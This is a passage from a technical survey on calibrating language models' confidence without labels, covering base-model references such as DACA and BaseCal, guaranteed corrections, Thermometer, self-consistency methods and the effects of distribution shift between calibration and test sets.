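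## Calibrating language models with unlabeled questions and a reference model

To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and answer questions. Post-training usually makes the answers more accurate but the confidence less reliable. A developer without labels can therefore use the base model as a reference and correct the post-trained model's confidence by comparing the two models on unlabeled questions.

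### Why post-training makes models overconfident

Base models can be much better calibrated than their post-trained versions. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up selection of MMLU exam questions in 57 subjects, Kong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.021 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.253 for the post-trained version. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.031 and 0.127.

Two studies measured calibration error after successive stages of post-training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested versions of Olmo2-7B on trivia questions. The table gives the ECE after each stage.

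| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B, medical | Olmo2-7B, trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example responses | 0.149 | 0.163 |
| Preference training on pairs of better and worse responses | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | 0.252 | 0.212 |

Part of the explanation lies in what each stage rewards. Pretraining minimizes the NLL of the next token. If a sentence continues with word A in 70% of cases and word B in 30%, the average NLL is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning typically rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one. If A is right in 70% of cases and the model answers A with probability a, the expected reward is

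0.7a + 0.3(1 − a),

which is highest at a = 1. Pretraining thus favors accurate probabilities, while this kind of reward favors certainty.

Rewards can't explain the overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning, which also minimizes NLL. Fine-tuned models may become overconfident in the way Guo and colleagues proposed for image networks, by continuing to raise their confidence after they fit the training examples. Tan and colleagues list further explanations from earlier research, including overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data, biased reward models and the loss of knowledge acquired in pretraining, but they don't say which matters most.

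Calibration error is smaller in larger post-trained models, but it doesn't disappear. On trivia questions, the ECE of post-trained Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.341 with 7 billion parameters to 0.209 with 72 billion. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers must be able to run the base model to make the comparison. Base models can also be poorly calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Kong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.135 for the base version of Ministral-3-8B, not much better than the 0.169 of its post-trained version.

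### DACA: fitting a temperature where the models agree

Luo and colleagues use the base model's probabilities in place of labels to fit a temperature. In a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen letter as the next token. The simplest version of the method runs both models on the unlabeled questions and picks the temperature T that brings the post-trained model's probabilities q_k closest to the base model's probabilities p_k, by minimizing the average of

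Σ_k p_k × log(p_k / q_k).

This is ordinary temperature scaling with p_k as a partial label for each option k. It made the post-trained models underconfident, and Luo and colleagues traced the problem to questions that the two models answer differently.

The effect of a disagreement follows from the derivative of the loss. If z_k are the post-trained model's logits, the derivative with respect to 1/T is

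Σ_k q_k z_k − Σ_k p_k z_k.

The first sum is the average logit weighted by the post-trained model's probabilities. As T rises, these probabilities become more equal, and the sum falls from the highest logit toward the unweighted average of the logits. The second sum doesn't depend on T. The loss is lowest where the two sums are equal. If the second sum is below the unweighted average, the two sums are never equal, and the loss keeps falling however high T goes.

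With two options, a question pushes the temperature toward infinity exactly when the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below one half, so every disagreement does this. Luo and colleagues state the same result for k options when the probability is below 1/k, but it doesn't always hold for more than two. Disagreements usually raise the temperature, but they can also lower it. Suppose the post-trained model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0. The models disagree, but the best temperature is about 0.66, because the post-trained model gives the last two options a little probability and the base model gives them none.

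Raising the temperature would be right if the post-trained model were as unreliable on these questions as the base model's probabilities imply. But it is often more reliable, because post-training has improved its answers. In an example with 100 two-option questions, the base model has a confidence of 0.7 on every question and gets 70 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The post-trained model has a confidence of 0.95 on every question.

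| | Questions | Base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer | Base model right | Post-trained model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 80 | 0.7 | 62 | 62 |
| Different answers | 20 | 0.3 | 8 | 12 |

The post-trained model is right on 74 questions, so its best temperature is 2.81. Matching the base model on all 100 questions gives a temperature of 6.01 and a confidence of 0.62, which is 12 percentage points too low.

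Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) fits the temperature only on questions where the models agree. In the example, this gives a temperature of 3.47 and a confidence of 0.70. The remaining error of 4 points is the difference in accuracy between the two models. Luo and colleagues show more generally that a model whose confidence perfectly matches that of a calibrated base model still has an error equal to the difference in their accuracies.

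DACA also assumes that the temperature fitted on questions where the models agree suits the other questions. Models tend to agree on easier questions, where the post-trained model is more often right, so the fitted temperature can be too low for the rest. The error in the example goes in the opposite direction, and which error is larger can't be determined from unlabeled questions.

The table gives the ECE of several post-trained models on questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and MathQA (mathematical word problems).

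| Model | Questions | Uncalibrated | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | 0.212 | 0.070 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MathQA | 0.328 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
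| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MathQA | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

DACA's small advantage over labeled temperature scaling on MMLU is largely due to a weak baseline. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject, and MMLU's validation set has only about 27 questions per subject. On MedMCQA, where they used 30% of the dataset for fitting, the two methods performed almost equally well for Qwen2.5-72B. DACA can also do much worse than labeled temperature scaling, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics.

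DACA needs only answers and probabilities from the two models, so the reference doesn't have to be the model's own base model. For GPT-4o, which has no public base model, Luo and colleagues used three small base models from other developers. Gemma-3-12B, the best calibrated of them, gave the ECE of 0.070 in the table. Qwen2.5-7B gave 0.078 and Llama-3-8B 0.080.

For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues asked each model whether the generated answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this version of DACA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.310 to 0.052.

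DACA fits the temperature to pairs of predictions on the unlabeled questions. The analysis assumes that these questions are independent draws from a single distribution. In the experiments, Luo and colleagues matched them closely to the test questions by splitting MedMCQA and MathQA at random and, for MMLU, by taking the unlabeled questions from the same subject as the test questions.

A later method, *SupportCal* (2026), weights each question instead of keeping or dropping it. It computes the weights from pretrained reference models, then fits a single temperature against the post-trained model's own base model.

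### BaseCal: scoring answers with the base model

Tan and colleagues extended the use of base models to answers in free text. Their first method, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the base model the question together with the post-trained model's answer. The new confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's n tokens:

confidence = (1/n) × Σ_t P_base(token t | question and earlier tokens).

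If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the confidence is their average, 0.80. Their product, 0.49, is the probability of that exact wording, and it falls as answers get longer even if they are equally likely to be right. The average avoids this problem, but it isn't the probability of any event. Even if a base model predicts tokens with perfect calibration, its average token probability could differ from its share of correct answers, so we need experiments to find out whether the score is calibrated.

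ReEval has to run another large model on every answer. The second method, BaseCal-Proj, avoids most of this computation by learning to reconstruct the base model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities.

1. Collect the post-trained model's answers to unlabeled questions.
2. Run both models on the same questions and answers, and store the final-layer hidden state before each token.
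3. Fit a matrix W and a vector b so that W × (post-trained state) + b is as close as possible to the base model's state, measured by squared distance.
4. In use, apply this projection to the post-trained model's states, feed the result to the base model's output layer, and average the token probabilities as before.

The model still generates its answers from its original states, so the answers don't change. Both methods require access to the base model's weights, and the projection also requires the post-trained model's hidden states, which rules out most models available only through an online service.

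Tan and colleagues tested the methods on four sets of factual questions, using another language model to judge whether the answers were right. The table shows the ECE for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.

| Questions | Uncalibrated | Stated confidence | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
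| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.357 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

On TriviaQA, calibrating with the base model's confidence worked almost as well as calibrating with labels. But on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it left an ECE of about 0.3, more than three times the error with labels. For the other two models, ReEval also did much worse on SQuAD than temperature scaling with labels. Its ECE was 0.322 compared with 0.097 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.213 compared with 0.059 for Olmo2-7B.

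ReEval reports the base model's confidence without any fitting, so these errors show that the base model was badly calibrated on the answers it scored. A calibrated reference model would make up for missing labels, but good calibration on trivia evidently doesn't imply the same on SQuAD.

The projection reproduces the base model's confidence fairly well. Its average ECE over all models and datasets, including MMLU, was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for ReEval. A more complex projection with three layers had mixed results. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the ECE on Natural Questions to 0.205, below the base model's, but raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.039 to 0.153. Because the projection is trained to imitate the base model, it can only be better calibrated if its errors happen to lower its confidence, so developers can't count on the improvement.

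On MMLU, where the two can be compared, ReEval had a lower ECE than DACA for all three models (0.038 against 0.047 for Llama, 0.039 against 0.070 for Qwen and 0.047 against 0.056 for Olmo2). The projection beat DACA for Llama and narrowly for Olmo2, but not for Qwen.

ReEval scores each test answer directly, so it needs no calibration set and assumes only that the base model's scores are calibrated on the test questions. The projection needs unlabeled questions to learn how the two models' hidden states are related, and it also assumes that this relationship holds for the test questions. In the main experiments, the unlabeled questions and the test questions came from the same dataset. Tan and colleagues also tried the projection on datasets it wasn't trained on.

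### When a correction is guaranteed to help

Neither DACA nor BaseCal is guaranteed to improve a model. Kong and colleagues determined when such a guarantee is possible. They treat the post-trained model as the primary model and assume that the reference model is calibrated. Their main theorem states that, for proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, some correction is certain to lower the primary model's expected loss if and only if the two models can't both be calibrated.

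One direction of the proof assumes that both models could be calibrated at once. The outcomes might then occur with exactly the probabilities that the primary model gives, in which case any change to those probabilities would increase the expected loss, so no correction is safe.

For the other direction, Kong and colleagues consider every combination of true frequencies that would make the reference model calibrated. In the investment example from earlier, the reference forecast is always 50%, while the primary forecasts are 10% for group A and 70% for group B. The groups are equally large, so the true frequencies must satisfy

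(frequency in A + frequency in B) / 2 = 0.5.

The primary forecasts average 40%, so they lie outside this set. The correction moves them to the nearest point in the set, a step called projection. For the Brier score, "nearest" means the smallest squared distance, so both forecasts rise by 10 points, to 20% and 80%.

The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point inside brings it closer to every member of the set, and one of those members is the truth. In terms of squared distance,

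distance(truth, original) ≥ distance(truth, corrected) + distance(corrected, original).

The last term is therefore the smallest possible improvement. In the example, the improvement is 0.02 for all possible frequencies. The table shows how much each set of forecasts adds to the Brier score compared with forecasting the true frequencies.

| True frequencies in A and B | Original forecasts (10%, 70%) | Corrected forecasts (20%, 80%) |
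|---|---|---|
| 20%, 80% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 30%, 70% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the correction barely reduces a large error. In the middle row, it makes a correct forecast for group B wrong, but the larger improvement in group A outweighs this. The average gap between forecast and frequency stays at 10 points in that row, so the guarantee for the Brier score doesn't extend to lowering the calibration error.

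Kong and colleagues connect the theorem to an economics result about betting. Suppose one person believes the reference forecasts and another believes the primary ones. A third person can offer each of them bets that look slightly favorable and still make an average profit of almost 10 cents per investment on $1 bets, whether or not the investments double. This riskless profit is possible exactly when the two sets of forecasts can't both be calibrated.

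#### The penalty for an imperfect reference

Real reference models are never perfectly calibrated. Kong and colleagues therefore prove that

improvement ≥ A − B × √ε,

where A is the improvement guaranteed with a perfect reference, B measures how far the correction moves the forecasts, and ε is the reference model's calibration error, summed over the possible outcomes.

The investment example shows how conservative this bound is. For the Brier score, A is 0.02 and B is 0.283, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if ε is below 0.005, which with two outcomes means that the true share of investments that double is within 0.25 percentage points of the reference forecast of 50%. The correction actually lowers the Brier score whenever the true share is above 45%. The bound supports the idea that a slightly wrong reference can still help, but it is too strict for a developer to use in judging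 whether a particular one will.

#### Mixed results against DACA

For language models, the method works with reports, each consisting of an answer and a confidence rounded to the nearest percentage point. The unlabeled questions provide the joint distribution of the two models' reports, or how often each report from the base model occurs together with each report from the post-trained model. The method then computes a corrected report for each report of the post-trained model, after which the base model is no longer needed. The correction can change the answer as well as the confidence, but accuracy hardly changed in the tests.

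The table compares the ECE of this method, DACA, and temperature scaling with labels for models with about 8 billion parameters from three families.

| Model and questions | Base model | Post-trained model | DACA | Kong and colleagues | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
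| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

Each label-free method has the lower ECE in three rows, though the two are nearly tied for Qwen3 on CommonsenseQA. DACA has the better Brier score in four rows. The guarantee therefore doesn't make the projection, the newer method, better on average, but it may offer some protection. For Ministral-3 on CommonsenseQA, DACA raised the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.210, while the projection lowered it to 0.178.

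The projection helped Llama-3.1 least, even though its base version is the best calibrated of the three, so the reference's calibration doesn't explain the pattern. Kong and colleagues point out that this base model often has low confidence, so it provides less information. To check that the base models' information mattered, they tried a reference that always gave all options equal probability. For Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux, this lowered the ECE only from 0.127 to 0.115.

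The theorem assumes the joint distribution is known, but in practice a developer has to estimate it. With four answers and 101 confidence levels, each model has 404 possible reports, so the 1,531 unlabeled questions used for MMLU-Redux can cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs of reports. If the post-trained model gives a report that never occurred during fitting, the method leaves it unchanged. This happened for up to about 6% of the test questions.

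The guarantee also holds only for questions with the same joint distribution, on which the reference model is still calibrated. The tests came close to meeting this condition. For MMLU-Redux, the unlabeled questions came from MMLU's validation set, and for CommonsenseQA, they came from the same dataset.

Kong and colleagues also calculated how many labels it takes to confirm that a base model has a lower ECE than its post-trained version. On average, fewer than 200 were enough in eight of nine cases, but Ministral-3 on CommonsenseQA needed 750. A base model that passes this check may still be poorly calibrated.

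### Answers that come from reasoning

A base model is a less natural reference when the post-trained model reasons before it answers. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the post-trained models wrote out their reasoning first, while the base models answered immediately. Post-trained Qwen3 answered 82.5% of the MMLU-Redux questions correctly, compared with 77.2% for its base model.

Kong and colleagues also tried replacing the post-trained model's confidence with the base model's probability for the same answer, much as ReEval does. The ECE fell only from 0.127 to 0.123 for Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux, and it rose from 0.169 to 0.246 for Ministral-3 on CommonsenseQA. These results are much worse than ReEval's on MMLU.

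Part of the reason is that the base model's probabilities are too low for the better answers. The base version of Qwen3 has an accuracy of 77.2% and an ECE of 0.031, so its average confidence in its own answers is at most 80.3%. Its average probability for another model's answers can't be higher than that, but 82.5% of those answers were right. Disagreements cause the same problem in DACA, and the problem grows as reasoning increases the difference in accuracy.

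*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports similar difficulties. It compared two substitutes for labels on five Qwen3 models and five datasets, including mathematics and trivia. One was the base model's confidence in the post-trained model's output. The other was self-consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question several times. The base model's confidence did worse for all the models and on all the datasets.

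Self-consistency isn't always the better choice. Tan and colleagues tested a related measure, based on how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, and found an ECE of 0.244 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, compared with 0.031 for ReEval. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, just as separately trained image networks can agree on a wrong class. Together, these results suggest that a base model is most useful as a reference for short answers given without reasoning.

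A base model may still add information in other cases. One of Kong and colleagues' simplest baselines averages the confidences of the base and post-trained models. On MMLU-Redux, it had a better Brier score than both DACA and the projection method for all three model families. A temperature can only rescale the post-trained model's confidence, while the average also uses the base model's confidence on each question. However, the developer has to run the base model on every question to compute the average.

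### Predicting a temperature from the questions

Labeled data from other tasks can take the place of a reference model. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict a temperature for a new task from its unlabeled questions. The network, ψ, receives the language model's internal features for a question and returns a positive number. The temperature for a task with N questions is the average of these numbers:

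T = (1/N) × Σ_n ψ(features of question n).

Training requires labeled questions from many tasks and repeats four steps.

1. Pick a task at random and draw a batch of its questions.
2. Average the network's outputs over the batch to get a temperature.
3. Compute the NLL of the correct answers at that temperature, plus a penalty for implausible temperatures.
4. Adjust the small network to lower this total, leaving the language model unchanged.

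Shen and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a model from 2023. For each of the 57 MMLU subjects, they trained the network on the other 56. They also tested the method on reading-comprehension datasets with free-form answers, where the language model judged whether its own answer was correct. The table gives the average ECE.

| | MMLU | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.260 | 0.127 |
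| One temperature from the other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted with test labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

The method in the second row uses no data from the new task, so the difference between the second and third rows shows how much the unlabeled questions help. On MMLU, a shared temperature achieved about 71% of the improvement possible with labels, and the unlabeled questions added another 21%. On reading comprehension, they added only about 6%. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, Thermometer and the shared temperature performed about equally well for this model.

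Thermometer did better than temperature scaling with fewer than about 30 labeled questions. Labeled baselines fitted on samples this small, like the one for DACA on MMLU, are therefore easy to beat. Thermometer's network also improved with more training tasks, especially between five and ten. A network trained on the 7-billion-parameter model improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions too.

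The method assumes that the unlabeled questions are independent draws from the distribution of the new task's test questions. Under this assumption, Shen and colleagues prove that the gap between the average from N questions and the value it would have with unlimited questions shrinks at least as fast as √(log N / N), up to a constant factor. The proof does not show that this value is the right temperature.

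The second assumption is that the relationship between features and temperature carries over from the training tasks. If two tasks have questions with the same features but the model makes more mistakes on one of them, Thermometer gives both the same temperature. Unlabeled inputs can't resolve this ambiguity, although training on many similar tasks makes a large error less likely.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) introduces SECL, a method that needs neither a reference model nor labeled tasks. Models are often better at judging an answer than at stating how sure they are, so SECL asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "True" as a training signal for its confidence. On four small models and four subject areas, SECL lowered the ECE by 56% to 78%, and the trained confidence was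 better calibrated than the signal it was trained on.

SECL trains the model during use, with the incoming questions as the unlabeled data, so it doesn't need a separate calibration set that resembles the test questions. The method still depends on the model's evaluation of its own answers, and a model that assigns high confidence to a false claim may also rate answers based on that claim as true.

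## When the unlabeled calibration set and the test set differ

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which the unlabeled calibration data and the test data share a distribution. In practice, a developer calibrates a model on the inputs available and then applies it to inputs that arrive later or come from elsewhere. If the calibration distribution u differs from the test distribution q, a method can estimate accuracy on u perfectly and still give the wrong confidence on q.

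### An example with two groups

Suppose a model answers questions from an easy group A and a hard group B, always with a confidence of 0.9. It gets 80% of group A questions and 60% of group B questions right. Group A makes up 80% of the unlabeled calibration questions but only 20% of the test questions.

| | Calibration set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
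| ECE at the original confidence of 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| ECE at a confidence of 0.76 | 0 | 0.12 |

A method that estimates the calibration set's accuracy exactly lowers the confidence to 0.76. The ECE on the test set falls from 0.26 to 0.12, but the calibration set contains no evidence of the remaining error. If the model instead starts with a confidence of 0.65, the same method raises it to 0.76, and the ECE on the test set grows from 0.01 to 0.12.

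Calibration can fail on a different test set even when the calibration set is labeled. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures with labels from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and applied them to another collection, MIMIC-CXR. The temperatures were below 1, so they raised confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) did not improve consistently across the four settings tested, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers in all four.

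### How large the error can be

The total variation distance d between u and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example, d is 0.6 if the questions within each group have the same distribution in both sets, because u and q then differ most on group A (80% against 20%).

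Let a(x) be the probability that the model answers input x correctly. If the labels follow the same rule in both distributions, a(x) is the same in both, and we can bound the accuracy gap in three steps.

1. The gap is accuracy on u − accuracy on q = Σ (u(x) − q(x)) × a(x).
2. The inputs that are more common in u have a total excess probability of d. The inputs that are more common in q have the same total excess, because both distributions add up to 1.
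3. The gap is largest if a(x) takes its highest value on every input that is more common in u and its lowest value on every input that is more common in q.

Therefore

|accuracy on u − accuracy on q| ≤ (highest a − lowest a) × d ≤ d.

In the example, the tighter version gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which matches the gap in the table. A developer who doesn't know how much accuracy varies between inputs can use only the looser version, which allows a gap of 0.6.

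If confidence varies, the same argument applies separately at each confidence level, using the distance between the inputs that receive that confidence in u and those that receive it in q. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that a covariate shift leaves the accuracy at a given confidence unchanged if and only if the average of a(x) over the inputs with that confidence is the same in both distributions.

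In one example, the inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centered on −0.5 in one domain and 0.5 in the other, and the distance d between these curves is 0.38. But the model gives x and −x the same confidence, and the true probabilities are also symmetric, so the shift doesn't affect calibration. For instance, the model gives both 1 and −1 a probability of 0.75 of being in the first class, but each belongs to it half the time. The model is therefore 25 percentage points too confident at this level in both domains.

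The condition also implies that the model with two groups would be calibrated for every mixture of them if its confidence were 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. A correction that is right within each group, rather than only on average, stays right however common each group is.

Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss. They add an output layer, trained on source labels, that estimates the probability of each class. The loss penalizes differences between the layer's average estimates on source inputs and on target inputs of similar confidence. Because the layer is trained without target labels, the loss can't detect a change in how labels depend on inputs.

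### Coverage of prediction sets

A similar bound holds for prediction sets, which contain every label whose misfit score is no higher than a threshold. Split conformal prediction finds the threshold by sorting the scores of the true labels of n calibration examples from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, it takes the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, which is the 90th lowest score when n is 99. If the calibration and test examples come from the same distribution, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average.

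If the calibration examples come from u and the test example from q, coverage is at least 90% minus d, with d now measured between distributions of input-label pairs. Once the threshold is fixed, whether the set contains the correct label depends on a single example, so the probability that it does can differ by at most d between the two distributions. For example, if a threshold covers 95% of group A and 70% of group B, coverage is 90% on the calibration mixture and 75% on the test mixture. This 15-point loss is well below the bound's maximum of 60.

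Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result in which every calibration example may come from a different distribution. The developer gives each example a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for examples that probably resemble the test example. For independent examples,

loss of coverage ≤ 2 × Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

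where d_i is the distance between the distributions of example i and the test example.

The proof compares the real data with data in which the test example has traded places with a calibration example.

1. Pick an example at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The test example has weight 1.
2. By the definition of the weighted threshold, the score of the example picked is above it with a probability of at most 10%.
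3. Swapping the picked example with the test example changes the probability of any event by at most the distance between the original and swapped scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) spells out why this distance can't exceed the distance between the original and swapped data: the scores are a function of the data, and applying a function never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.
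4. For independent examples, the distance between the original and swapped data is at most 2d_i. Averaging over the random pick gives the bound.

When all the calibration examples come from the same u, the factor of 2 makes this bound looser than the one from the direct argument, but it covers gradual drift and shows how much weighting can help. Suppose a developer has 500 examples in order of time, and each step back adds 0.001 to the distance from the test example. The table compares equal weights with weights that shrink by a constant factor per step.

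| Weights | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 points | 500 |
| Factor of 0.99 per step | 19 points | 196 |
| Factor of 0.95 per step | 4 points | 39 |

With the factor of 0.95, the test example carries 5% of the total weight. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high and sets the threshold near the 95th percentile of the other scores, which makes the sets larger. If the data don't drift, weighting preserves the coverage guarantee but makes the sets less precise. On records of electricity use in Australia, the unweighted method's coverage fell far below 90% over a long period, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

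A developer computes importance weights from the data by assuming covariate shift. Barber and colleagues' weights don't require a particular kind of shift, but the developer has to choose them in advance, knowing roughly which examples are relevant. The developer also can't tell from their theorem whether coverage will be too low or too high. Coverage falls if outcomes become harder to predict over time and rises if they become easier.

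Conformal prediction also normally needs a labeled calibration set, but *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (2025) uses an unlabeled one. It assigns weights to all possible labels of each calibration input so that a statistical test could not distinguish the calibration examples from the labeled training examples. The result therefore depends on how well the training data represent the calibration data, as well as on the match between u and q.

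### How the two sets come to differ

The two-group example is a change of mixture, in which the same kinds of input occur in new proportions. A model can look well calibrated on a mixture yet be poorly calibrated on every part of it, because overconfidence on one part can offset underconfidence on another. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, demonstrated this with ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted ImageNet photographs. They pooled 76 versions of the images, which differed in the type and severity of corruption, and fitted one temperature to the pool. Confidence then matched accuracy much better on the pool than on the individual versions.

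In a more extreme case, the calibration set is missing a class entirely. Suppose a clinic's spring photographs include no cases of a summer rash, which makes up 10% of its summer photographs. If the model is right on 80% of everything else but never recognizes the rash, its accuracy drops from 80% in spring to 72% in summer, and no analysis of the spring photographs could have predicted the drop.

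Missing classes also cause errors in methods that assume known class frequencies. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) constructs a stream of unlabeled ImageNet pictures in which only 50 of the 1,000 classes ever appear. If a method assumed that all classes were equally common, its assumed frequencies would put 95% of the inputs in classes that never occur.

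Drift over time can combine several of these changes. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) lists changes in how inputs look, changes in class frequency, and correlation between successive inputs. Correlation matters even without a lasting shift, because it makes a calibration set less varied than an uncorrelated set of the same size. For example, sixteen photographs of the same patient carry little more information about a clinic's patients than one photograph does.

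Small batches therefore cause the largest errors when similar inputs arrive together. If a developer in the two-group example draws 16 calibration questions at random from the test distribution, the share of group A will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, which changes the estimated accuracy by only 2 points. If the questions arrive in blocks and all 16 come from one group, the estimate is 0.80 or 0.60 instead of 0.64.

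In the extreme case, a model has to adapt to one input at a time. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, point out that a single input provides little information about the distribution, and that selecting inputs by confidence can let in ones the model gets confidently wrong. Their method therefore takes its targets from the original model's geometry instead of estimating them from the incoming data. It had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations of network, protocol and input order that they tested on three image datasets. They judged it by accuracy, so the result does not show whether its confidence is reliable.

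A concept shift can create a gap even if u and q contain the same inputs. If accuracy in group A fell from 80% to 50% because the correct answers had changed, overall accuracy on the calibration mixture would fall from 76% to 52%. The distance between the two sets of inputs would still be zero, but the bound would not apply because it assumes unchanged labels.

### Two tests with language models

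Two recent studies of language models fitted a label-free correction on one dataset and tested it on another. Such tests are uncommon.

#### BaseCal on unfamiliar datasets

BaseCal-Proj reconstructs the base model's confidence from the post-trained model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues trained it on questions from one of four datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD) and tested it on the others. For comparison, they did the same with temperatures fitted to labels.

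For Llama-3.1-8B, the projection's ECE was essentially unchanged on a new dataset, averaging 0.0005 lower than on the one it was trained for. The ECE of labeled temperature scaling rose by 0.089 on average. The largest rise across the three models tested was 0.216. Tan and colleagues explain that a temperature is fitted to the accuracy on one dataset and fails when accuracy changes, whereas the projection never uses labels. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes fitted temperatures as highly specific to their datasets and proposes adjusting the model and the temperature together during training.

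However, a change in ECE only measures stability, and a method's ECE can stay high. The table combines these changes with the average ECE on the same four datasets when training and test questions came from the same dataset.

| | Projection, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average ECE, same dataset | 0.203 | 0.063 |
| Average change on another dataset | −0.0005 | +0.089 |
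| Implied average ECE on another dataset | 0.202 | 0.152 |

Temperature scaling with labels from the wrong dataset still gave a lower average ECE than the projection. The published average changes may count the four same-dataset cases as zeros. If they do, the implied ECE of temperature scaling would be about 0.18, which is still lower than the projection's. Both methods improved on the uncalibrated model, whose average ECE was 0.384.

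The projection is stable because most of its error comes from the base model, which has an average ECE of 0.190 when it scores the answers directly. That error depends on the test questions and hardly at all on the questions used to train the projection. A developer who has no labels can benefit from this, since questions from another dataset seem to work almost as well as questions from the test dataset. The result doesn't show that the projection is preferable to labels from a related task. All four datasets consist of short factual questions, so the test provides little evidence about a move from trivia to something like medical advice.

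#### Agreement between two answers

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* introduces a method, BASC, that replaces labels with the model's agreement with itself.

1. Ask the model each unlabeled question twice, and record whether the two final answers agree.
2. Give the first response a score, such as the average probability of its tokens.
3. Fit a rising step function that converts the score into the share of agreements at that level.
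4. In use, generate one response and report the converted score as its confidence.

A single agreement is a very noisy measure of how consistently a model answers a question, but the noise averages out over many questions with similar scores. If consistency is close to accuracy, the converted score is also a good estimate of how often the answer is right.

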